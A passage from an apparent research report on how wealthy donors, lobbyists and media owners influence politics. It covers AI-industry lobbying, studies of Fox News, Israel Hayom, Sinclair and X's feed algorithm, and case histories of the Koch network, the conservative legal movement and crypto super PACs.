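The lobbying's effect is hard to measure because most bills fail anyway. Members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by October 2026, according to a count that POGO cites. Only about 2% or 3% of bills normally become law, so even if lobbyists stopped every AI bill that would otherwise have passed, they probably stopped only two or three.

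The companies did get a gentler alternative to legislation on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised in a White House accord to regulate themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces none of the fines in the June draft bill. The accord would be valuable to the industry if Congress decided that it made a law unnecessary, though Trahan's proposal in November suggests that she still thought one was needed.

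From January 2027, AI companies that want light regulation will mostly try to block federal laws rather than pass them. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. To stop a strict AI law, the companies would therefore need only 41 senators or the president. Blocking state laws will be harder, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and the companies would have to fight in each state separately.

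## Media ownership: natural experiments and recent purchases

A lobbyist can offer a senator research and draft amendments, while the owner of a newspaper, television channel or social network can offer good publicity. Owners can also try to change voters' minds directly. Most of the effect of a campaign advertisement fades within weeks, but an owner can present the same point of view to the same people every day for years.

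### What owners can change

An owner can influence politics by choosing which subjects a newsroom covers, how it describes them and which politicians it promotes. Israel Hayom, a free Israeli daily, is an example of all three. Sheldon Adelson, an American casino billionaire and one of the largest Republican donors, launched it in July 2007. *Media Ownership as Political Investment* (Grossman, Margalit and Mitts, 2020) compared its text with that of Yediot Ahronot, the country's main centrist daily.

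Israel Hayom's front pages carried more about Iran, terrorism and the Palestinian Authority, while Yediot's carried more about unemployment, strikes and elections. This matters because security threats tend to push Israeli voters to the right. Israel Hayom also tended to write "Judea and Samaria" where Yediot wrote "settlements", and more often used "invader" where Yediot preferred "asylum seeker". Its coverage of Benjamin Netanyahu and his right-wing Likud party was more favourable. Most of the difference was on the front pages. The inside news pages were much more alike and showed little sign of Adelson's politics.

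Owners can also bargain with politicians over coverage. Before the 2015 election, Netanyahu discussed a possible deal with Arnon Mozes, the owner of Yediot. Netanyahu would persuade Israel Hayom not to publish a special weekend edition, which would have taken advertising from Yediot, and Mozes would give him supportive coverage. Police found recordings of the conversations, which became part of the criminal case against Netanyahu. He denies wrongdoing. A bargain like this can work even if coverage changes no votes, as long as the politician believes coverage changes votes.

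Readers limit how much an owner can slant a newspaper. More slant drives away readers who disagree with it, and they are the people the owner most wants to persuade. Grossman and colleagues argue that an owner who doesn't need a profit can slant the paper more, because he can keep those readers by cutting the price. Israel Hayom loses about $27 million a year, according to *Media Ownership as a Political Investment*, the same researchers' summary on the JOP Blog. Musk's nearly $500 million in donations to the 2026 midterms would have covered such losses for about 18 years.

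### Fox News

The best-known natural experiment on slanted news involves a new channel rather than a change of owner. Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996. Cable companies could carry only a limited number of channels and reached agreements with Fox at different times, so some towns received it years before their neighbours.

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox News on cable by November 2000. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it. Voting patterns in the two groups had not been diverging before the channel existed, which makes it less likely that Fox News reached towns that were already turning Republican.

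Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races, although Fox News barely mentioned most of the candidates, so viewers seem to have moved towards the party in general and not just George W. Bush. Part of the gain came from higher turnout, especially in Democratic districts.

About 35% of American households could receive Fox News in 2000. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel raised the Republican vote share nationwide by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes. If the channel's effect there matched the national average, the lower estimate would mean it added roughly 9,000 Republican votes out of the six million cast in the state.

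A small change in the total vote can mean a larger effect on the people who watched. The persuasion rate is the share of people reached, and not already in agreement, who change their vote because of a message. For Fox News it is approximately:

persuasion rate = 1.024 × (change in vote share ÷ extra share of people watching)

The factor of 1.024 adjusts for people who already voted Republican and for people who would otherwise not have voted. In one version of the estimate, the channel raised the Republican share by 0.42 points and added 12.7% of residents to its audience, so the persuasion rate was 1.024 × 0.42 ÷ 12.7, or about 3.4%. Another version gives a rate of 8.3%.

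Both figures count anyone who remembered watching in the past week as a viewer. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour makes the audience much smaller and raises the persuasion rate to between 12% and 28%. The number of people persuaded is the same either way, so the effect on votes shows what an owner gains better than the persuasion rate does.

The result depends partly on how towns are weighted. An earlier draft found no effect when it weighted all towns equally and included some with unreliable data. With the unreliable data removed and towns still weighted equally, the gain is 0.4 points in comparisons within counties. In comparisons within congressional districts it is 0.14 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The published estimates give larger towns more weight, which makes sense for measuring the effect on total votes, but the effect in small towns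 is less certain.

*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) uses a different natural experiment, Fox News's channel number on each cable system. Viewers watch a channel more if its number is low, and the numbers vary from place to place for reasons that have little to do with politics. An extra two and a half minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share by about 0.3 points. Using a model of viewers' choices, Martin and Yurukoglu also estimated that without Fox News, the Republican vote share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008.

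The 2008 figure is less certain than the 0.3-point estimate because it depends on a simulation of an America without Fox News. But its direction fits DellaVigna and Kaplan's finding that the effect did not shrink between 2000 and 2004. The effect should have shrunk if viewers had gradually learned to discount the channel's bias, although a growing audience may have offset increased scepticism among some viewers.

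### Israel Hayom's readers and votes

Fox News attracted people who already leaned Republican. Israel Hayom also reached many people who would never have paid for a right-wing newspaper, because its staff handed out free copies in shopping malls and stations and at large road junctions. In a 2016 survey, 55% of left-leaning Israelis said they read it at least once a week, compared with 77% of those on the right.

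Israel Hayom reached about 20% of the public by the end of 2008, 17 months after its launch, and had caught up with Yediot's readership by late 2010. It is harder to say when the two papers' content diverged. Grossman and colleagues counted phrases typical of right-wing party platforms and found that the papers' front pages were largely similar until 2010. By 2015, Israel Hayom's contained over 27% more right-wing language than Yediot's.

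Israel Hayom's headlines had shifted earlier. Coders read the two papers' main headlines from the six months before the February 2009 election, without knowing their order, and judged that 41% of Israel Hayom's leaned right, compared with 22% of Yediot's. Word counts can miss a headline's slant, so Israel Hayom probably favoured the right within its first 19 months.

To measure the effect on votes, the researchers tracked readership and election results in different parts of the country. The estimated vote share of right-wing parties was 2.1 percentage points higher in places at the 75th percentile of readership than in places at the 25th. The newspaper had no detectable effect on turnout, so it seems to have won these votes by changing people's minds. JOP Blog reports gains for the right in both the 2013 election, five and a half years after the newspaper's launch, and the 2015 election.

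People weren't randomly assigned to read Israel Hayom, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment. Areas that were moving to the political right for other reasons might have been more likely to read the paper. The researchers tried to rule this out by predicting its readership from the readership of older newspapers before the launch, and got similar results. Before 2007, the areas that later read it most were also slightly less right-wing than others. But the readership figures come from surveys of only 100 to 300 people in each area and leave out Arab Israelis, who mostly use Arabic-language media.

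The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media-criticism website, reports the effect as at least two seats for the right in three elections. The parliament has 120 seats, so in an election with four million votes, two seats represent about 67,000 votes. Over three elections this comes to about 200,000. Grossman and colleagues cite a report in the newspaper Haaretz that Israel Hayom lost $190 million in seven years, which makes the cost:

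$190 million ÷ 200,000 = $950 per vote

Each switched voter counts as two net votes, so the cost is about $475 per net vote, almost three times the $170 that Spenkuch and Toniatti calculated for television advertising in an American presidential race. The comparison is rough because the countries, years and voting systems differ, and the estimate of seats is a minimum. Still, advertising looks cheaper for someone who wants votes in a single election.

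Adelson also got more access to Netanyahu than an advertiser would expect. According to telephone records, Netanyahu spoke to him about three times a month between 2012 and 2015, and to the paper's editor more than once a week. In the run-up to the 2013 election, Netanyahu and the editor spoke 15 times in 19 days, often in the hour before the paper finalised its front page. The calls may have given Netanyahu as much influence over the paper as they gave Adelson over the government.

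Netanyahu also protected the paper. In 2014 a bill that would have stopped large newspapers from being given away free passed its first vote in parliament, and Netanyahu phoned Adelson three times that evening. He called an early election soon afterwards, which Grossman and colleagues attribute to the bill. After winning in March 2015, he made himself communications minister and killed the bill. This clearly benefited the owner, but Netanyahu's own career depended on the paper, so he had good reason to save it without being asked.

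### How quickly a new owner changes the news

Someone who buys an existing outlet gets its audience on the first day, whereas a new newspaper takes years to find readers. Sinclair Broadcast Group, a conservative company that owned 193 American television stations in 2017, completed its purchase of the smaller Bonten group on 1 September that year. Transcripts of local news from June to December can be used to compare coverage before and after the purchase.

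Within four months, national politics rose by about three percentage points as a share of the news on the acquired stations, compared with other stations in the same areas. That is nearly a minute of a half-hour programme. Over the same period, local politics fell by about 1.5 points, and the language used in national political stories moved to the right by about as much as stations typically differ from one another.

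Politics probably wasn't the only reason. Sinclair can produce a national story once and broadcast it on all its stations, whereas a story about a town council interests only one area. Its new stations also increased their coverage of scandals involving President Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have avoided. The transcripts don't show whether any viewers changed their votes.

Other large companies that buy stations do not necessarily do what Sinclair did. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases by the three largest American television groups. All three gave more time to advertisements during local news. Coverage of local events and politics also changed a great deal, but it rose under some owners and fell under others.

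In France, the billionaire Vincent Bolloré gained control of the Canal+ television group in 2015. Its news channel, i-Télé, became CNews in 2017, after a month-long strike and the departure of many of its journalists. In *Hosting Media Bias*, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2022) studied the takeover using records of guests on French television and radio. Far-right guests received more airtime under Bolloré, but the records do not measure how viewers voted.

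### Places with fewer alternatives

The largest effect on votes was in Russia. In 1999 NTV was the only national television channel there outside the government's control, and its signal reached about three-quarters of the population. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared otherwise similar areas with and without the signal in that December's parliamentary election. Access to NTV reduced the government party's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the main opposition parties' combined share by 6.3 points.

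That is more than twelve times the effect of Fox News in a town that received it. The government party, Unity, was only about three months old, so most voters had no settled opinion of it, and they had few other places to hear criticism of it. American voters in 2000 had long known the Republican Party and could watch several other news channels. An owner can also lose such power easily, as happened in Russia in April 2001, when the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV.

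Italy had the longest lag between the spread of a media outlet and its measured effect on votes. Silvio Berlusconi's television channels spread across the country in the early 1980s, reaching some towns several years before others. They showed films, soap operas and quiz programmes, and at first no news. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) found that towns with early access gave his party about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, when he first ran for office. The difference persisted for five elections.

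The early programmes weren't political, so propaganda can't explain the result. People who had watched the channels as children had weaker cognitive skills and less interest in civic life as adults, and the researchers suggest that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populism. Nobody could have planned this effect, and ten years is too long to wait for an investor who wants to influence a particular election.

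The table separates the time until content changed from the time until votes did.

| Outlet | Change in content | First measured change in votes |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | From its launch in 1996 | Four years after launch |
| Israel Hayom | Within about 19 months of launch | About five and a half years after launch |
| Sinclair's new stations | Within four months of purchase | Not measured |
| NTV | During the 1999 campaign | Within about three months |
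| Berlusconi's channels | Entertainment from the early 1980s | About ten years after early access |
| CNews | Relaunch within two years of the takeover | Not measured |

Some of these lags could have been shorter. DellaVigna and Kaplan looked for an effect in 2000, when many towns had received Fox News only recently, and Berlusconi couldn't win votes before he had a party. Israel Hayom may also have changed some votes in 2009, since the Seventh Eye counts three elections. NTV shows that an established channel can affect an election within one campaign, but only under conditions that rarely exist in a long-standing democracy.

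### Why the effects are often small

People tend to choose news they already agree with. In 2000–01, 54% of those who watched Fox News for at least half an hour a week called themselves Republicans, compared with 26% of everyone else. Some may have become Republicans because of the channel, but many must have chosen it for its politics, and an owner gains little by trying to persuade viewers who already agree.

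Competition weakens an owner's influence as well. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a smaller effect in towns whose cable systems offered more channels. They also describe an experiment by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, who gave people in the Washington area free subscriptions to either the Washington Post or the more conservative Washington Times before a 2005 election for governor. The Post increased support for the Democrat. The Times appeared to do so too, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. If even a conservative paper did not help the Republican, slant may matter less than the news itself, which was bad for Republicans that autumn.

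In the station purchases that Martin and colleagues studied, viewers barely responded to the change of owner. The stations that Sinclair bought in 2017 lost about 600 households from a typical audience of 25,000, a fall that could be due to chance. But stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than competitors in the same areas. Viewers may leave slowly, or Sinclair may have bought stations that already had smaller audiences.

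An owner also needs staff to produce the news, and the dispute at i-Télé shows that many may refuse to work for him. The outlet loses money and experience when they leave, but their departure can also make the owner's job easier, because their replacements know what he wants when they join.

Good Authority's *Rich people who own newspapers can shift elections. Israel shows how* (2022) raises the question of whether a paper like Israel Hayom could change the result in an American swing state. Its success would be hard to copy, because Israel Hayom had a 40% readership by 2015 in a small country where people still read print newspapers and one daily had dominated the market. An American owner who wanted to reach so many people would more likely buy a television network or a social media platform.

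### Musk's purchase of Twitter

Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter, which he later renamed X, in April 2022 and completed the $44 billion purchase that October. Users supply a social network's posts for free, so its owner doesn't have to hire reporters or commission articles. The owner's influence comes from the algorithm that chooses which posts each person sees and in what order.

Musk used this control for himself within four months. Schiffer and Newton (2023), in the technology newsletter Platformer, reported that his post about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden, and that engineers then changed the system to multiply the weight given to Musk's posts by 1,000. The episode shows how quickly a platform's owner can promote one person, though it concerned Musk's popularity more than his politics.

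A second change may have come during the 2024 presidential campaign. *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X* (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024) found that views of Musk's posts jumped by 138% from around 13 July, the day he endorsed Donald Trump, compared with a smaller change for other prominent accounts. A change to the algorithm could explain the jump, but so could public interest, because a gunman had tried to kill Trump the same day and Musk's endorsement was major news. Researchers outside the company can't tell which explanation is right from view counts alone, because they can't see the algorithm's settings.

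*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether X changes opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. The algorithmic feed added posts from accounts the user didn't follow and reordered the rest. The chronological feed showed only posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The researchers worked without X's cooperation and paid people to keep to their assigned feed.

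Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of it, and Democrats' views hardly changed.

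The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% in the chronological feed to 17.1% in the algorithmic one. Liberal posts were more common in both feeds, but their share rose only from 32% to 33%. The algorithm changed the sources of posts more than their political leaning. The share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

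Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. Users who switched it on began following more conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they later returned to the chronological feed. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect. That experiment tested only the effect of leaving the algorithm, after users had chosen many of their accounts under its influence.

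This result does not show that Musk bought votes. The researchers did not measure voting, and the algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The estimate of the effect of switching the algorithm on is also based on only about 1,200 people, the minority who had chosen the chronological feed and may differ from other users in ways the survey missed.

Most importantly, the experiment compares two feeds under the same owner. It shows that X's algorithm can change political opinions within seven weeks, but not how much of that change is due to Musk. An earlier analysis found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. Measuring his effect would require the same experiment under the previous owners, which nobody ran. The experiment also ended about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, so it did not measure X's effect on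 the 2024 election.

### Paramount, TikTok and outlets owned by AI companies

The family of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle, has made some of the largest recent media purchases. Oracle sells computing capacity to AI companies, so part of the family's wealth comes from AI. Skydance, the film company run by Ellison's son David, agreed to merge with Paramount in July 2024 and completed the deal, worth about $8 billion, in August 2025. The merger gave David Ellison control of CBS and its news division.

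That October, Paramount bought The Free Press, an online publication critical of mainstream news organisations, and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News. In December she held back a finished *60 Minutes* report about a prison in El Salvador to which the Trump administration had deported migrants. The correspondent called the decision political, while Weiss said the report needed more work. CBS broadcast it in January 2026. One delayed report can't show whether the network's coverage as a whole has shifted. Judging by Sinclair's example, researchers would need to compare transcripts from before and after the purchase.

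Paramount could soon reach many more viewers. In February 2026 it agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, for about $110 billion including debt. Combining the two companies' news organisations could save money, as Sinclair's national stories do. Any change in content might then reflect cost-cutting as much as the Ellisons' political views.

Oracle also has a share in TikTok's American business. In January 2026 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, handed control of that business to a new joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an AI investor from Abu Dhabi, each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The venture is responsible for retraining the algorithm on American users' data. Within days, some users complained that the app was suppressing videos critical of the Trump administration. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. A technical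 fault and deliberate suppression would look the same to someone whose video got no views, so the complaints alone are weak evidence of suppression.

Control of TikTok is also more divided than control of X. No investor can decide alone what the algorithm should promote, and investors with different interests may want to avoid a political fight that would drive away users. But outsiders would find it much harder to notice a change to the algorithm than a change in CBS's evening news.

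AI companies have begun to own media outlets themselves. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025 in exchange for shares, and his rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI in February 2026. Musk already controlled both X and xAI, so the first deal didn't give him any new political power, but it gave xAI a source of text for training its models and a place to offer its chatbot, Grok, to hundreds of millions of people.

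OpenAI made a much smaller purchase in April 2026, when it bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology and business. OpenAI said the hosts would keep their editorial independence. The show's audience is small by television standards but includes many investors and founders. Owning the show may improve OpenAI's reputation in the industry, but it is unlikely to affect many votes.

Some technology investors buy outlets with the open aim of balancing the views of others. In Israel, a group led by the technology entrepreneur Assaf Rappaport is buying 75% of the television station Channel 13 through a nonprofit, according to JNS's *Israeli left ecstatic as high-tech group acquires ‘Channel 13,’ but impact doubtful*. One person JNS interviewed compared him to Adelson, as someone prepared to lose money to influence public debate. If rich people on both sides own popular outlets, the outlets'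 effects may partly cancel out, as those of rival advertising do.

Even a buyer with cash must complete the purchase before changing anything. Musk took six months to buy Twitter, and Skydance took 13 to buy Paramount, partly because regulators had to approve the merger. Stations that Sinclair bought changed their coverage less than four months after the purchase. At that pace, someone who agreed to buy an American network in early 2027 could change its news before the November 2028 election. It is much less certain that enough viewers would change their votes by then. Evidence from Fox News suggests a gain in vote share of less than one percentage point in places that receive the channel.

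## Case histories of large donors: Koch, crypto and Elon Musk in 2024

The largest donors usually combine several uses of money and continue for years, so a study of one television channel or one lobbying campaign covers only part of what they do. Case histories can follow them across elections, think tanks, lobbying and appointments, and can record effects that appear decades after the first payment. *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, 2022) argues that research on individual billionaires overlooks organised groups of donors who work together over a long time.

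However, historians tend to choose donors who succeeded. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist who studies conservative networks in the American states, told Good Authority that he had counted at least six attempts by liberals to build a rival to one of those networks. Few people have heard of these attempts, and anyone who knew only about the conservative network would overestimate the chance of success. Case histories also have no comparison group, so they are better evidence of the order and speed of events than of what the money caused.

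### The Koch network

Charles and David Koch, the brothers who ran the industrial company Koch Industries, wanted lower taxes, less regulation and smaller government. *The Koch Effect* (Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez, 2016) traces their political work back to the 1970s. They were major backers of the Cato Institute, which opened in 1977. In 1980 David Koch ran for vice-president on the Libertarian Party ticket, which won about 1% of the vote. The brothers then gave up on third parties and turned to advocacy groups, including one founded in 1984 to campaign for tax cuts and deregulation.

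The Kochs built their most effective organisations more than 25 years after the Cato Institute was founded. In 2003 they began holding seminars twice a year for rich donors. Thirteen people attended the first, but later ones drew more than 400, and the price of admission rose to at least $100,000. Donors at the 2014 seminars pledged just under $300 million. In 2004 the Koch network launched Americans for Prosperity (AFP), which lobbies legislators, buys advertisements and organises volunteers both during and between elections. AFP had paid directors in 19 states by the end of 2007 and in 34 by 2015. By then the whole network employed 1,200 people full time, about three and a half times as many as the Republican Party's main national committees.

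In the first 15 states that AFP organised, two-thirds of its directors had already worked for Republican campaigns or politicians. Once established, the organisation could influence a decision in a single season. In Tennessee, Andrew Ogles helped Republicans win a supermajority in the legislature in November 2014 and then became AFP's state director. Within months he ran radio advertisements and sent canvassers against some of the same legislators because they were considering the Republican governor's plan to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state's hospitals and Chamber of Commerce supported the plan, but it failed in the legislature.

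The first policy effect that Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez measured came in 2011, seven years after AFP's launch. That year, 41% of states with a paid AFP director (12 of 29) restricted public employees' right to bargain collectively, compared with about 14% of states without one. After they allowed for party control, union strength and unemployment, having a director was associated with a 28-point increase in the probability of a restriction. Public opinion in a state did not predict whether it passed one. But AFP chose where to put its directors, and it may have preferred states whose legislators already wanted to weaken unions. Business associations had also sought such laws for decades.

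AFP had help from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an older group that drafts "model bills" for state legislators to copy. Conservative politicians and activists founded ALEC in 1973, and companies and rich donors pay for much of its work. Many state legislators work part time and have few staff. Hertel-Fernandez (2022), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, found that those with the least time and resources relied most on ALEC's drafts. ALEC also offers legislators research, talking points and witnesses for hearings. This is close to Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy to allies, since ALEC gives legislators an almost finished bill.

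State legislators introduced nearly 2,900 bills based on ALEC models between 2010 and 2018, and more than 600 of them, about one in five, became law, according to an investigation published by the Center for Public Integrity. State legislatures pass a much larger share of their bills than Congress does, so the success rate alone does not show that ALEC made a difference.

Better evidence comes from what happened after some of the bills passed. In *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez studied eight states that adopted ALEC bills aimed at public-sector unions, with support from AFP or an allied network of think tanks. The share of public workers in unions fell by about five percentage points, and the revenue of the main teachers' union fell by about 17% of its average level. Neither had been falling just before the laws passed, which makes it less likely that the unions'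 decline led to the laws. Hertel-Fernandez cautions that something else could still have caused both the laws and the decline.

If the laws did weaken the unions, a donor who helped pay for the campaign behind them could keep gaining from it for years. Public-sector unions give money to Democrats and encourage their members to vote and volunteer, so smaller unions make later conservative laws easier to pass.

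The network has also lost some fights. In 2015 it persuaded Republicans in Congress to let the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods, stop making new loans. But Boeing, Caterpillar and General Electric depended on the bank, and business lobbyists got it reopened within six months. In the 2024 presidential primaries AFP's political arm supported Nikki Haley, who lost heavily to Donald Trump, and Trump's tariffs contradict the free trade the Kochs favoured. Hertel-Fernandez's *State Capture* (2019) presents the state networks as very effective, but Matt Grossmann's *Red State Blues* (2019) argues that Republican victories in the states changed policy much less than either side expected.

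### The conservative legal movement

Donors can also pay to advance people's careers and wait for those people to reach positions of power. In the 1970s American conservatives thought liberals dominated the law schools and, through them, the courts. Conservatives invested tens of millions of dollars in response, according to Steven Teles, a political scientist who wrote the standard history of the effort (interviewed in Holland 2014, *Long Before McCutcheon, Conservatives Invested in Pushing Our Legal Culture Rightward*). The money went to law firms that brought test cases, to the teaching of free-market economics in law schools, and to the Federalist Society, which invites conservative speakers to address law students. The conservatives were partly copying the Ford Foundation, which had earlier paid for liberal legal groups.

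In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), Teles describes people learning by trial and error, without a master plan. He thinks conservative foundations succeeded because they were willing to wait decades, while liberal donors wanted measurable results in two or three years. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, thinks the book's most important finding is that public demand for legal change is not enough, because somebody must also train the advocates and judges who can bring it about.

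One part of this effort provides unusually good evidence of cause and effect. From 1976 a research centre funded partly by companies and conservative foundations ran two-week economics courses for federal judges, paying for beachside hotels and letting judges bring their families. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democratic presidents. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compared judges' decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same courts. After attending, judges ruled against regulatory agencies more often and became more likely to send offenders to prison.

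The organisers admitted judges in the order they applied, and the courses were usually full, so neither the organisers nor the judges fully controlled when a judge attended. Some judges may still have applied because their views were already changing, and Ash and colleagues could not entirely rule this out. If the estimates are right, the donors influenced sitting judges without having to wait for a vacancy.

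Influence through appointments took much longer. In June 2022, the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that the Constitution protected a right to abortion. The journalist Peter Canellos told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the *Dobbs* opinion, saw it as the culmination of a 50-year project. Leonard Leo, the Federalist Society's co-chairman, had advised Trump on his Supreme Court choices. But a religious movement with millions of voters had also campaigned against *Roe* for decades, and Trump could change the Court only because three seats became vacant in four years.

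Donors cannot fully control the people they train. *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics* cites Teles's observation that the conservative John M. Olin Foundation helped make law and economics respectable, after which moderate liberals came to dominate the field. Even so, the movement's success has attracted far larger gifts. In 2022 CNN traced a gift of about $1.6 billion to Barre Seid, an electronics manufacturer who had given shares to a nonprofit led by Leo. The nonprofit passed on more than $200 million to other conservative groups in a year. An AI founder could likewise donate shares without first selling them.

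### Paying for AI-policy staff

Philanthropists worried about the dangers of AI have also tried to gain influence by funding policy jobs. The main funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supports the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. They were working in Washington about a year later.

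Critics told Politico that the fellowships gave one billionaire's concerns too much weight in Congress. They feared that staff would focus on hypothetical catastrophes and neglect present harms such as algorithmic discrimination. Some also suspected that strict licensing rules would help OpenAI and Anthropic by burdening their smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy had financial or personal ties to both companies.

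Defenders of the fellowships answer that Congress has too few people who understand AI and would depend even more on company lobbyists without the fellows. Scientific societies have paid for similar fellowships since 1973. Horizon says it does not tell its fellows which policies to support, but a funder can still influence policy by choosing which applicants to pay.

Nobody has measured whether the fellows changed any decision. The same funder also gave more than $15 million to RAND, a research organisation. Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Officials had other reasons to write such rules, since ChatGPT had made AI a major public issue within the previous year. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January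 2025.

### Crypto money in 2024

The cryptocurrency industry moved faster, after an early setback caused by one of its own large donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, gave money to both parties before the 2022 elections. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* reports that prosecutors later alleged he had illegally steered tens of millions of dollars in contributions to gain influence over crypto regulation, though they dropped the campaign-finance charge. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Fortune (2024) reports that the collapse ended the momentum of crypto bills that members of both parties had been working on.

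Other crypto companies resumed political spending in 2023 through a super PAC called Fairshake. Its main backers were the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By the end of the year, Fairshake and two sister committees had raised $78 million, according to FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake*. One sister committee supported Democrats and the other supported Republicans, so the industry could reward sympathetic politicians in either party.

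In February 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. It reportedly saw her as a future ally of Elizabeth Warren, the crypto industry's leading critic in the Senate. The advertisements attacked Porter's integrity. Fairshake's advertisements almost never mentioned crypto, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024). Porter came third in the 5 March primary, from which only the top two candidates advanced.

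Porter would almost certainly have lost even without Fairshake's spending, because she finished more than a million votes behind the second-placed candidate. At $200 per vote, Sides and colleagues' estimate for Senate advertising, $10 million would have changed about 50,000 votes. Even if advertising worked ten times as well in a primary, it would not have closed the gap. But a politician considering whether to oppose the crypto industry might have noticed only that Fairshake spent $10 million and Porter lost.

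Sherrod Brown's race in Ohio was closer. Brown, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Banking Committee, where crypto bills had stalled. CoinDesk's *Crypto PACs Dominate Ohio Senate Race, Spending $40M on Sherrod Brown's Foe* (2024) reports that the committees devoted $40 million to helping his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had given to Fairshake, stopped contributing because he was angry that the committees had targeted a seat Democrats needed to keep their Senate majority.

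Brown lost by about 206,000 votes, or 3.6 percentage points. At $200 per vote, the $40 million in crypto money would have won Moreno 200,000 votes, most of them from Brown, which is enough to change the result. But it probably won fewer votes than that, because the two sides spent a combined hundreds of millions of dollars. Crypto money may have decided the race, but any Democrat would have had a hard time winning in Ohio, which Trump carried by 11 points on the same day.

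Moore (2024) reports in *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* that crypto super PACs had spent $120 million nationwide by late September. Nearly all the candidates they backed won, although many were safe incumbents.

### How much crypto money explains the GENIUS Act

On 18 July 2025, about two years after Fairshake was set up, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on crypto. It regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for each dollar of tokens. In return, they gained a clear legal status that banks and payment companies could rely on. The bill passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122.

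The bill would have passed the Senate even if Moreno, who won the Ohio race, had voted against it. Brown would have lost his committee chairmanship even if he had been re-elected, because Republicans won 53 seats and would still have had a majority with 52. If Fairshake made a difference, it probably did so by electing other friendly candidates or by frightening politicians it never targeted, as in Chamon and Kaplan's theory of threats.

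There is some evidence for both. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the bill. Two of them, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, had won close races in 2024 with about $10 million each from Fairshake's Democratic committee. Brown became more cautious when he ran again in 2026. Ackley reports in *Crypto Super PAC Draws Notice, Fear With Huge Campaign War Chest* that Brown's campaign called cryptocurrency part of the American economy and promised to keep an open mind. He had good reason to fear another $40 million of spending, but Congress had also settled part of the argument by then.

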